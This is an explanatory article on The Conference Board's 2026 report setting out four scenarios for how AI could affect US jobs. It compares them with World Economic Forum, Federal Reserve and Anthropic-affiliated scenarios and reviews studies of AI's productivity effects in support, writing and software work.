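# The Conference Board's Four Scenarios for AI and US Jobs

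## The report and what it means by a scenario

On 15 September 2026 The Conference Board, a US business membership organization and think tank, announced a report on how artificial intelligence (AI) could change the American labor market. The report describes four scenarios, or possible futures that a company or government can plan for, without settling on one. They range from AI mostly helping people with the jobs they already have to AI putting a historic number of people out of work.

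Randall (2026), in *What AI means for jobs*, an article for the financial advisers' trade publication InvestmentNews, gives the four in about a sentence's length each:

1. In gradual augmentation, AI mainly helps workers rather than replacing them.
2. In concentrated gains, a limited set of industries and roles captures most of the productivity benefits.
3. In uneven disruption, some occupations lose many jobs while others grow.
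4. In massive displacement, job losses could rival the most severe economic shocks in US history.

Randall's account doesn't define the scenarios any further, so how we interpret them depends a good deal on what words like "augmentation" and "displacement" mean, and on who chose those words.

### Who published it

The Conference Board began in 1916 as the National Industrial Conference Board, soon after the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire and the Ludlow Massacre of striking miners, when relations between American companies and their workers looked explosive. Today it is a nonprofit with about 2,000 member companies and other organizations, including most of the Fortune 500. Outside business circles, people know it mainly for economic indicators such as the Consumer Confidence Index.

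The Conference Board's members have a stake in the subject because they employ many of the workers in question and decide whether to buy AI and what to do with the people whose tasks it takes over. Two days after the announcement, the organization held a webcast, *Preparing America's Workforce for the AI Era*, with speakers from Toyota, a large employer, and IBM, which sells AI to other businesses. It also runs an AI Leadership Summit for executives. Its researchers, writing in Fortune (2026) in May, told corporate leaders that they would have to win workers' trust to introduce AI successfully, and advised them to use AI to augment workers rather than replace them where they could. They argued, partly on business grounds, that people who think they are replaceable disengage and eventually leave.

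None of this makes the four scenarios wrong, but it suggests they were written for executives who have to make decisions about hiring and training before the evidence is in. It also makes the fourth scenario, mass job loss, a little more interesting than it would be from a labor union. A group of large employers has little to gain from frightening the workforce, so including that scenario is some evidence that its analysts take the possibility seriously. It doesn't show how seriously, because listing an outcome is easy.

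David K. Young, president of The CEO Center, one of The Conference Board's research centers, speaks for the report. The center is almost certainly the Committee for Economic Development (CED) under a new name, although this is an inference and not based on an announcement of the change. In August 2024 The Conference Board (2024) announced Young's appointment as president of CED, which it called its public policy center. The CEO Center runs the organization's webcasts on US domestic policy, and it is listed first among the centers on the organization's website, where an earlier menu listed CED.

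The report comes from CED, The Conference Board's policy center. Business leaders and government officials started CED in 1942, and it shares credit for the Marshall Plan. The Conference Board describes it as nonpartisan and business-led, with chief executives and other senior executives as trustees. The Conference Board has a separate center for economics, strategy and finance. A report from the policy center is more likely to aim at getting policymakers and executives to act than at predicting the unemployment rate, which may be part of why this one contains scenarios.

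The report's formal title, authors, length and method remain unconfirmed. The press headline of the announcement, The Conference Board's *AI Could Reshape the US Workforce in 4 Very Different Ways* (2026), may not match the report's title. Randall relays a good deal of evidence from the report, mostly published studies of AI at work plus some adoption figures, which makes the scenarios look like a reading of existing research. It is unclear whether the authors also interviewed experts or ran an economic model, and this affects how far readers can rely on the four categories. The organization had addressed the subject before in a brief for business and policy leaders, The Conference Board of Canada's *Future-Proofing the Workforce for the AI Era* (2024), which deals with the US labor market despite its Canadian publisher.

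### What can happen to a paralegal

Most of the vocabulary in this debate concerns the difference between a job and the tasks a person does in it. "Paralegal", for example, is an occupation, a kind of job that many people hold at many employers. In an invented example, a paralegal at a law firm has six tasks: reviewing documents, searching for precedents, drafting routine filings, checking citations, interviewing clients and keeping track of court dates.

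If AI could perform or assist with the first four tasks, two thirds of the occupation's tasks would be exposed to AI. Economists call this share task exposure, and it describes only what the technology could do. The firm may not have bought the software, or the partners may not trust it. Even if the firm has bought it and the partners trust it, the paralegal could either keep or lose the job.

The Conference Board has its own measure of this kind, the AI and Automation Risk Index, which draws on a US database of what people do in each occupation. Randall reports that in 2024 the index rated about 48 percent of tasks in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as highly exposed, against 23 percent in manual trades and production. The first number is a share of tasks, not a prediction that half of all engineers will be out of work. Exposure scores also go out of date quickly because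 they depend on what AI can do in the year someone computes them, and AI has changed a lot since 2024.

AI can augment an exposed task, meaning it helps while a person still does the work, or automate it. If the software sorts ten thousand emails by relevance and the paralegal then reads the top five hundred, that is augmentation. If the software reviews all ten thousand and no person reads any, that is automation. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, defines automation as the use of technology for work activities that would otherwise take human effort. It distinguishes this from "automation adoption", the actual deployment of such technology in workplaces. The second term is useful because people can go on doing a task by hand for years after it becomes technically possible to automate.

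The same use of AI can count as augmentation or automation, depending on whether one looks at the whole job or a single task. *Canada's Workforce in Transition* (Conference Board of Canada, 2025) describes a physician using a diagnostic tool that screens X-rays, looks for patterns in lab results, compares the patient's history with similar cases and suggests possible diagnoses. The physician combines this with clinical judgment and what the patient says, then decides on the treatment. The Conference Board of Canada calls this augmentation, which is accurate for the physician's job as a whole. But the tool also automates the first pass over the X-rays, a task that a person used to do. If a clinic employed someone mainly for that task, the same tool would automate most of that person's job.

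Jobs that compete with AI do not have to shrink either. The same Canadian study sorts roles into those that AI augments and those that compete with it. In 2024 the first group grew by 2.9 percent and the second by 1.6 percent. One would expect the augmented roles to grow faster, but one year of growth rates cannot show that AI caused the difference.

If the law firm described earlier has ten paralegals and AI cuts the paralegal time in an average case from 40 hours to 30, their labor productivity, which is output per hour worked, rises by a third. If the firm handles the same number of cases as before, it now has work for only seven and a half paralegals. If lower prices bring in a third more cases, it has work for all ten. Whether the paralegals' jobs come under threat therefore depends on how many more cases clients bring when the price falls, which exposure scores don't measure.

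If the partners respond to the slack by letting two people go, those two have been displaced, meaning they lost their jobs because software does their work or because the firm no longer needs it done. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model displaced workers as having to look for jobs in other occupations. This matters a lot for how much displacement hurts, because a paralegal whose firm goes bankrupt can apply to the firm across the street, while one replaced by software may find that the other firm has bought the same software.

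A firm can also shrink without displacing anyone. For example, it can wait for two paralegals to retire and not replace them. Graduates who would have applied for those jobs lose the chance without ever knowing it. Layoff counts don't include jobs lost this way.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability so that others can later check how accurate it was. A scenario describes something that could happen, without predicting that it will, in enough detail for planners to check whether their plans would survive it. Hospital staff, for example, can rehearse for an earthquake without believing one is likely this year.

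Young is clear that the report offers scenarios rather than predictions. Randall quotes him as saying that the challenge is "not to predict with certainty" what AI will do to jobs but to prepare for each possibility. As Randall relays them, the four scenarios have no probabilities, dates or thresholds, meaning numbers an observer could use to tell that the economy had entered one of them. The comparison with the worst shocks in US history comes closest to a threshold, but it leaves open which shocks count and whether to measure them by jobs lost, the unemployment rate or the length of the slump. It is also unclear how many industries make up a "limited" set in the concentrated gains scenario, and five out of a hundred would make for a different kind of economy than forty.

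Leaving out probabilities is defensible. No one has a track record of predicting the labor effects of a technology like this one, so a figure such as 15 percent would look far more reliable than it is. Readers would also tend to plan only for the scenario with the highest probability, which defeats the purpose of presenting several. But an employer with a fixed retraining budget has to weigh the scenarios somehow, and will rely on a hunch if the analysts give no numbers. This matters because a sensible budget for a 1 percent chance of massive displacement is very different from one for a 30 percent chance.

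That defense does not apply to thresholds. Defining massive displacement as, say, unemployment above 10 percent for two years specifies what the term means without predicting anything, so it involves no false precision. Without some such threshold, people can look at the same data and still disagree about which scenario has arrived. It is also hard even to ask clearly whether two of the scenarios could be true at once.

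The Conference Board does make one prediction with a timeframe. Randall reports that it expects, within three years, 60 to 70 percent of jobs in the cognitive workforce to involve collaboration between people and AI, and 15 to 25 percent to involve human-only work. Cognitive work means work with knowledge and information, as opposed to manual tasks. The remaining 5 to 25 percent is presumably work that AI does more or less alone, though Randall does not say so.

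This forecast can be tested over time, but it does almost nothing to separate the four scenarios. If the law firm keeps all ten paralegals and they all work with AI, the share of its paralegal jobs that involve collaboration is 100 percent. The share is still 100 percent if the firm lays off six and the remaining four work with AI. Because a percentage of existing jobs doesn't show how many have disappeared, the prediction could come true in both the mildest and the harshest of the four scenarios.

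### How others have built their scenarios

The Conference Board sorts its futures by outcome, meaning who gains and how many people lose their jobs. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (January 2026) sorts its futures by cause. It draws on the views of chief strategy officers and other experts and looks ahead to 2030. Its four futures combine whether AI advances exponentially or gradually with whether or not workers have the skills to use it.

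| | Workers have the skills | Workers lack the skills |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI progress | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| Gradual AI progress | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

*Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs*, a summary on the World Economic Forum's website, describes the four scenarios. In Supercharged Progress, many jobs disappear, but new occupations grow quickly, some of which involve directing teams of AI agents. In the Age of Displacement, businesses that cannot find skilled staff automate instead. They displace workers faster than schools and retraining programs can respond, and unemployment spikes. In the Co-Pilot Economy, an "AI bubble" bursts, and companies lose interest in mass automation and fit AI into existing work piece by piece. In Stalled Progress, companies deploy AI cautiously, routine jobs disappear, skilled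 trades become more valuable, and the productivity gains are concentrated in the firms and regions that already have the expertise.

With this design, a manager can use the Forum's two questions today to judge which box the economy is heading for, whereas The Conference Board's categories describe where it ends up. The Forum's boxes are also designed not to overlap. But the Forum has to assume that two causes are enough to determine how the whole economy turns out. Its questions don't cover government policy or how much more customers buy when AI makes something cheaper, the factor that decided what happened to the ten paralegals.

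The Conference Board's scenarios match the Forum's only roughly. The Forum's Co-Pilot Economy is close to gradual augmentation, and its Age of Displacement is close to massive displacement. Its closest match to concentrated gains is Stalled Progress, where AI advances slowly and workers are unprepared. The Forum's account suggests that gains can be concentrated because most firms never learn to use AI, rather than because AI is especially powerful in a few places. Some displacement occurs in all four of the Forum's scenarios, including the good ones. The good scenarios differ from the bad ones largely in whether people who lose their jobs can find others.

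Kevin Warsh, chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, described a different set of three scenarios on 16 November 2026, in a speech opening a San Francisco conference on productivity and jobs (Warsh, 2026, *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh*). Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes the main passages. In Warsh's best scenario, AI raises productivity and the benefits spread widely among workers and owners of capital. Growth stays above its long-run average and the country stays near full employment. In the second, growth is also above average, but automation displaces workers who cannot easily move into new jobs, and unemployment rises above the level the Fed would consider full employment. In the third, AI falls short of expectations. Returns fall for those who invested heavily in it, stock prices drop, and the economy slows. Warsh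 said this would bring "a more notable rise in unemployment". The economy would recover in time, but without the productivity gains.

Warsh's third path has no counterpart among The Conference Board's four scenarios, at least as Randall describes them. All four assume that AI works and describe who benefits and who suffers. Warsh describes a recession in which people lose their jobs because AI doesn't work well enough to justify what investors paid for it. The World Economic Forum does include a burst bubble, but presents it as an almost welcome correction that turns companies toward sensible uses of AI. An employer who prepared for all of The Conference Board's scenarios could still be unprepared for Warsh's, because retraining staff to work with AI is poor protection against a general slump.

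Conversely, none of Warsh's three paths sounds as bad as massive displacement. His colleague, the Fed governor Michael Barr, did describe something that bad when he outlined three paths in a speech in New York earlier in the year. According to Digital Watch's *Fed warns AI could trigger jobless boom and reshape labour market*, Barr warned of a "jobless boom" in which AI and robots replace many professional, service and manufacturing workers and leave many people "essentially unemployable".

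Warsh called the three paths "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts", and Young says the same of The Conference Board's four. The difference is that the Fed intends to support its scenarios with modeling and contingency planning. Warsh said that staff had started to use simplified economic models to assess what AI might do, and Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, describes contingencies ranging from a growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, noticed that Warsh, who had mostly promoted AI as a source of growth, spent more time on its dangers than in earlier speeches.

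The Fed's advisers have interests of their own, as The Conference Board's members do. The conference belonged to a task force that, according to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026), assesses the economic impact of technologies such as AI to inform the Fed's policy. Its leaders are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles I. Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic. *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026), which Senator Raphael Warnock's office published in August, describes all three as having direct financial ties to the AI industry and treats those ties as potential conflicts of interest. That is fair to point out, but few people know a great deal about AI without having money or a career that depends on it, and so far Warsh has not hidden the possibility that the investment boom goes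 wrong.

Jones is also the second author of the working paper by Korinek and colleagues, which does attach numbers to its scenarios. They assume how much cognitive work AI takes over between 2026 and 2030, then use a model to calculate the effects on growth, wages and unemployment. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment, which hardly anyone would notice. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls from 60 to 45 percent.

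The scenarios are still not forecasts. The results are only as good as the model, which relies on guesses about things nobody has observed, such as how fast a displaced analyst finds work in another field. But the numbers are specific enough for critics to dispute. If AI is doing half of today's cognitive work in 2030 and unemployment among cognitive workers is 6 percent, the model was wrong about something, and economists can look for the error.

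## Gradual augmentation: AI mainly helps workers do their jobs

In this scenario, people keep their jobs and do them with AI's help. A customer support agent still talks to the customer while software suggests replies, and a programmer still decides what a program should do but writes less of it by hand. This can hold across most of the economy only if AI leaves enough of each job undone that employers still need a person to do it, and customers want enough extra output to keep the faster workers busy. "Gradual" presumably means that people have time to learn the new version of a job before the old one is gone.

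Studies of individual workers provide decent evidence that AI can help people who stay in charge of the work. The scenario depends just as much on whether customers will want the extra output, and the studies contain almost no information about that.

### The early experiments

According to Randall, The Conference Board's report cites studies of customer support agents, people doing writing tasks, software developers and management consultants. All four studies tested AI models that are now several generations old.

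The customer support figure, 14 percent more issues resolved per hour, comes from *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023). They studied a Fortune 500 business software company that had given its support agents a chat assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant suggested replies during each conversation, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. In the 2025 version, published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* with data on 5,172 agents, the average gain was 15 percent.

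The gains varied widely around the average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 percent more issues per hour, while the best agents gained little speed and the quality of their conversations declined slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents with two months of experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months of experience and no assistant. Some of the improvement came from learning, because agents who had been using the software still worked faster during outages than they had before it arrived. Newer agents were also less likely to quit.

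Weaker workers also seem to rely on AI more. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba, the lowest-performing fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions about 39 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent for the highest-performing fifth.

The writing study, Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, was a randomized experiment. In early 2023 they recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the two tasks, half of them got access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. On the second task this group took 40 percent less time, and graders who didn't know who had used ChatGPT rated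 their work 18 percent higher. People who had done badly on the first task improved most. The ChatGPT group also enjoyed the work more.

The way the professionals used ChatGPT fits this scenario less well. A third of the group reported submitting its first answer unchanged. About half reported editing, but most of those spent less than two minutes on it, and the editing didn't raise their grades. Graders scored raw ChatGPT output as highly as the work of the professionals who used it. So the people in this experiment were faster with AI, but on these tasks they added no quality that graders could detect. An employer might therefore question whether it needs professionals for these tasks, and Noy and Zhang say it isn't obvious whether the results are evidence for augmentation or displacement.

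Noy and Zhang themselves caution that the tasks were short and self-contained and needed no knowledge of a particular company or customer. In a follow-up survey, many of the people who weren't using ChatGPT at work and called it useless there said it lacked this knowledge. Real jobs require a lot of it, so people probably contribute more in an office than they did in the experiment. But employers can give an AI system company documents, so this knowledge protects workers less than it did in 2023.

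*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomized trials covering 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In trials that began in 2022 and 2023, the companies gave a random subset of developers GitHub Copilot, which at that time mainly suggested the next few lines as a person typed. Developers who used it completed 26 percent more tasks a week. The standard error is about 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent, and the single figure in Randall's account makes the result look more certain than it is. At Microsoft, the gains were clear for recent hires and junior staff but not for senior staff. Between 30 and 40 percent of the engineers never tried the tool, although it was free for them.

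In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), some of whom had access to GPT-4. According to Cui and colleagues' summary, AI raised productivity by 12 to 25 percent on 18 tasks resembling everyday consulting work. But consultants with AI were less likely to reach the correct answer on a task chosen because it was beyond the model's ability. Randall's article gives the drop as 19 percent, but the original measure is 19 percentage points, which is a larger drop. If 80 percent of unaided consultants got the answer right, a 19 percent drop would leave about 65 percent, while a 19-point drop would leave 61 percent.

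Keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee that the person catches AI's mistakes. The consultants who used AI could still apply their own judgment, yet they did worse than colleagues without AI. People sometimes find this result comforting because it shows that AI can't do everything and that human judgment still matters, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, and AI can do much more now.

None of these studies measured whether employers wanted more or fewer workers as a result of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their data can't show this, and that a firm could respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them or by trying to build AI that replaces them. The experiments also mostly compare a person using AI with a person working alone, but an employer deciding whether to keep the person needs to compare a person using AI with AI alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review of more than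 100 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. If that holds in ordinary workplaces, human-AI collaboration could be a stage that many tasks pass through on the way to automation.

### What programmers do with newer AI

AI tools have advanced furthest in software development, so that field best shows what augmentation looks like with roughly current technology. In addition to using autocomplete, a developer can now hand an AI agent a task and come back later to a finished set of changes.

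He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are batches of proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are added to the product. It did not limit how much AI its developers could use.

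The company hit the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. But other things changed at the company too, so He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two stricter methods, which compare users only with people who hadn't started yet, give gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. That is reasonable, but because the developers chose when to start, it is uncertain how much of the doubling AI caused.

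Developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

The number of people submitting code also appears to have grown by about half, since the company's total pull requests roughly tripled while the number per active developer doubled. Some of the additional people may have been managers, whose output rose more than anyone's. He and colleagues don't study hiring, and a growing software company might have added engineers anyway. Still, the company does not appear to have cut most of its engineers, even though AI wrote most of its code.

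AI helped people write code at this company, but it also partly automated code review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company didn't have to undo changes any more often than before, which is somewhat reassuring, although that is a crude measure of quality and misses problems that surface later.

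Handing tasks to AI agents may at first create new work in oversight and exception-handling, as The Conference Board's *A Framework for Agentic AI and Work Redesign*, an August 2026 guide for human resources chiefs, anticipates. But when AI produces more than people can oversee, employers have a strong reason to automate the oversight too. The interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that a growing number of pull requests is pushing developers toward AI review. Only 1 percent of the developers in that study had no experience with it. Most still used it as an aid, with 79 percent using AI to understand a change or guide their own review, and 13 to 23 percent letting it write review comments autonomously.

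The other large study from 2026, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang), examines how much of the extra code turns into products. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier, which avoids comparing adopters with people who were quietly using AI. The table shows the combined effect of using autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone.

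| What they counted | Increase after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17 times as many |
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | 180 percent |
| Projects worked on | 50 percent |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 30 percent |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks. AI writes code very quickly, but people still have to review it, decide what belongs in the product and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. At zero, the two inputs are like left and right shoes, where extra lefts are useless. Above one, they replace each other fairly easily.

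An elasticity of 0.25 is close to the shoe example. Suppose AI-written code and human effort have equal weight in economists' standard formula for this, and both start at 1. Output is then ((code^−3 + effort^−3) / 2)^(−1/3). If code doubles while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 percent, and no amount of extra code can raise it by more than 26 percent. The equal weights are only for illustration, but output has a ceiling with any weights as long as the elasticity is below one.

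This is probably the best argument for gradual augmentation. As long as people do some step that AI can't, making the other steps cheaper cannot make those people unnecessary, and it may well make their time more valuable. But AI may later be able to do that step too. The 0.25 describes how software teams worked with the tools they had between 2022 and 2026. The ceiling rises whenever a human step is automated, and He and colleagues watched a company automate much of one within a year.

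Newer evidence also complicates the finding that AI helps beginners most. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in *Science* of about 160,000 GitHub developers. Less experienced programmers used AI the most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gains were similar across engineering ranks. The results probably differ because a support agent can follow a good suggestion without fully understanding it, while a programmer has to notice when the AI's code is wrong. This matters for the scenario because employers have more reason to hire beginners if AI helps them catch up, and less if it mainly helps experienced workers. According to Randall, the Conference Board's report notes that several studies link AI exposure to lower employment among early-career workers.

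### The three-year projection

The Conference Board predicts that 60 to 70 percent of cognitive jobs will combine human and AI work within three years, which sounds like gradual augmentation. The basis for the prediction is unclear, because Randall attributes it to The Conference Board without mentioning a study or method.

The Conference Board's most closely related publication is its August framework for human resources chiefs. In it, the organization tells companies to decide which work goes to AI alone, which to people with AI and which to people alone, and the projection appears to use the same categories. The framework draws on interviews and focus groups with more than 75 senior human resources, talent and AI leaders, sessions of the organization's councils, a workshop for members and a simulation that members used. Its executive summary doesn't include the projection, so the connection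 is a guess. If the guess is right, the numbers reflect what well-placed people expect and plan, which has some value but is much less than a model anyone could check.

The framework supports reading the missing 5 to 25 percent as work for AI alone. The Conference Board's two figures leave 5 percent when both are at their highest (70 and 25) and 25 percent when both are at their lowest (60 and 15).

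But if AI does work alone, employment figures don't count that work as a job. If the percentages refer to today's cognitive jobs, between 5% and 25% of those jobs would have no person in them within three years, which would be startling in a prediction about collaboration. Perhaps the percentages describe tasks instead, or the ranges are rough and The Conference Board never meant them to add up to 100. The people in those jobs might also move into new ones.

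BCG has made a similar forecast. It expects AI to reshape 50 to 55 percent of US jobs over two to three years and thinks AI could replace 10 to 15 percent over five years, according to FOX 29's *AI expected to reshape most jobs, not replace them*. These figures cover all jobs, including manual ones, so they aren't directly comparable. BCG states the replacement figure directly, so readers don't have to work it out by subtraction.

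The 60 to 70 percent doesn't look hard to reach. Randall reports that 41 percent of US workers, in all kinds of jobs, said they used AI at the end of 2025. If "collaboration" includes using a chatbot to edit an email, much of the cognitive workforce may already qualify. A stricter definition would make the figure harder to reach. TechIntelPro's *AI impact on workplace remains muted despite high experimentation* reports on Conference Board research in which 60 percent of organizations were still at an early, mostly experimental stage with AI and only 11 percent had integrated it more deeply. But adoption can rise quickly once a company commits to it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labeled as AI-authored went from near zero to about 90 percent, with most of the rise in the ten months after the company set its target. If the projection fails,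 it may be because AI does more of the work alone than The Conference Board expects.

### Why help at work need not save jobs

Suppose AI helps every worker in some occupation, nobody's job is automated, and each person produces 25 percent more. The effect on employment then depends on the price elasticity of demand, written *e* below, which measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price. If people buy about 1 percent more when the price falls 1 percent, *e* is 1.

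If productivity rises by a factor *A*, here 1.25, and the price falls in proportion, the new price is 1/*A* of the old one, or 20 percent lower. Customers then buy *A*^*e* times as much as before. Each worker makes *A* times as much, so the number of workers needed changes by a factor of *A*^*e* / *A*, or *A*^(*e*−1).

With the same technology and the same amount of help, employment falls by about 11 percent when *e* is 0.5, doesn't change when *e* is 1, and rises by about 12 percent when *e* is 1.5. The law firm is an example of the middle case, since a third more legal work kept all ten paralegals busy.

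The formula needs several assumptions:

- Labor is the only cost, and AI itself is free.
- Competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers.
- Wages, hours per worker and customers' incomes stay the same.
- The product doesn't change in quality, and *e* is the same at every price.

The assumption about costs is the most favorable to workers. Suppose labor makes up only half of a firm's costs, and the rest goes to expenses such as rent and equipment that AI doesn't make cheaper. A 25 percent rise in productivity then cuts the price by only 10 percent, so customers have less reason to buy more.

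| Price elasticity of demand | Employment if the price falls 20% | Employment if the price falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −11% | −16% |
| 1 | no change | −11% |
| 1.5 | +12% | −6% |

In the right-hand column, some jobs are lost even when demand is fairly responsive to price. Keeping employment level would require an elasticity of about 2.1. If the firm faces little competition and keeps its price the same, customers buy no more than before and the firm needs 20 percent fewer workers, whatever the elasticity.

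Other assumptions err in the opposite direction. Better quality can attract customers without any fall in price. People also spend what they save on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere, though not necessarily ones that the displaced workers can do. The formula covers one occupation or industry and can't show what happens to total employment. The cost of AI also reduces the saving. At He and colleagues' company, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month in less than a year, though that is still small next to an engineer's salary.

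*A* should measure output as close as possible to what customers buy. For developers on GitHub, releases are much closer to that than commits are. Releases rose by 30 percent, which makes *A* 1.3 and, with *e* at 0.5, gives a 12 percent fall in employment. Using the 180 percent rise in commits instead would make *A* 2.8 and give a fall of 40 percent. When demand is elastic, using commits would overstate the rise in employment. Headline numbers from experiments on single tasks, such as the 40 percent time saving in writing, will usually exaggerate both job gains and job losses for the same reason.

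Nobody has a good estimate of *e* for most of the services that AI is making cheaper. Noy and Zhang suggest that demand for programming could expand so much if it became cheap that employment might even rise. They are less sure about advertising, since companies may want only so much of it. In early evidence from four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use of new apps. This slightly weakens the case that demand will absorb all the extra software. But many apps were already free, so the result reflects consumers' limited spare time more than their response to prices. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where there may be decades of unmet demand.

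For BCG's forecast, its analysts score each role on how many of its tasks AI could automate, whether AI replaces or augments the worker, and how much demand for the work could grow.

The Conference Board puts more weight on managers' decisions. In its August framework, it calls AI's effect on the size of a company's workforce a "design choice" and gives two examples. At Ingka Group, which runs most of the world's IKEA stores, an AI assistant took over nearly half of routine customer contacts, and the company retrained 8,500 customer service workers for a paid design business. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut 14 percent of its staff and told the rest to use AI.

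The contrast is real, but companies have less choice than it suggests. Ingka could keep its people because it had something else that shoppers would buy. If a company's customers don't want anything more from it, it can keep everyone on for a while out of decency, but then a competitor with fewer staff undercuts it.

BenefitsPRO's *Workers outpace employers in AI adoption and enthusiasm* (2025) reports on Conference Board research in which workers overwhelmingly believed that AI would improve their jobs but also expected it to shrink their organizations' workforces.

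## Concentrated gains: a few industries and roles benefit most

Most early experiments measured AI's benefits in a few jobs, such as customer support, programming and consulting. If the benefits stay in jobs like these, the outcome is The Conference Board's second scenario, concentrated gains.

The concentrated gains scenario is about who benefits from AI, while uneven disruption is about who loses work. Gains can be concentrated without anyone losing a job, as they would be if AI doubled what engineers produce and earn while everyone else carried on as before. If AI instead wiped out telemarketing jobs and the savings made thousands of products slightly cheaper, telemarketers would lose their work, but everyone who shops would share in the gains. The two scenarios can also happen together, since an industry that becomes much more productive may need fewer people.

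What counts as benefiting is also unclear. When AI makes a bank more productive, the money can go to its shareholders, its analysts, the landlords near its headquarters or its customers. So gains can concentrate in certain firms, roles or places, or among owners of capital, and evidence for one kind of concentration is often poor evidence for the others.

### Why the average can mislead

If an economy has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a day, and AI makes 20 of them 20 percent more productive without affecting the rest, those 20 will produce 24 units and the other 80 will still produce 80. Total output rises from 100 to 104 units, so output and average productivity both rise 4 percent. But the productivity of the median worker, the one in the middle when all 100 are ranked by productivity, doesn't change because that worker is one of the 80.

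Output would also rise by 4 percent if AI made all 100 workers 4 percent more productive, which would look much more like gradual augmentation. National productivity figures would be the same in both cases.

The total depends on how much the affected workers produced initially. If the 20 had accounted for 40 percent of output, the same improvement would have raised output by 8 percent, again without changing the median. This is plausible because people in well-paid jobs use AI more.

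### Firms that sell AI and firms that use it

The investment company Apollo Global Management found "zero financial payoff" from AI outside Big Tech, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. Big Tech sells AI and computing power to everyone else, so this may largely mean that the sellers are making money from AI while their customers aren't yet.

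Even if the finding is right, it doesn't show that AI was useless to the buyers. AI may not be helping them, they may need years to reorganize around it, or competition may have forced them to pass the savings on to their customers. In that last case, AI would add nothing to their profits, but the gains would be spread very widely.

According to Randall, the Conference Board's report finds that AI adoption is particularly high among larger firms and in professional services and finance. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues offer a reason why size might help. In their model, employees generate data as they work, and the firm uses it to automate some or all of the work. A company that handles 50,000 support calls a day would therefore have far more data to use than one that handles 50. The paper also finds that workers exposed to AI do better on average than other workers,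 particularly in occupations where firms do their own AI research instead of using the technology "out-of-the-box".

### Which roles benefit

Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, found that people in high-paying jobs that require more education are more likely to encounter AI, and that exposure has a small positive link with wages. This link doesn't show that AI raised pay, because well-paid office jobs involve many of the tasks AI is good at.

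Employers seem to pay more for AI skills. CBS News reports that Lightcast, a company that collects job ads, found that postings mentioning AI skills offered $18,000 a year more than similar ones that didn't, a premium of 28 percent. But Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* reports that only 2.6 percent of US postings required AI skills in 2025.

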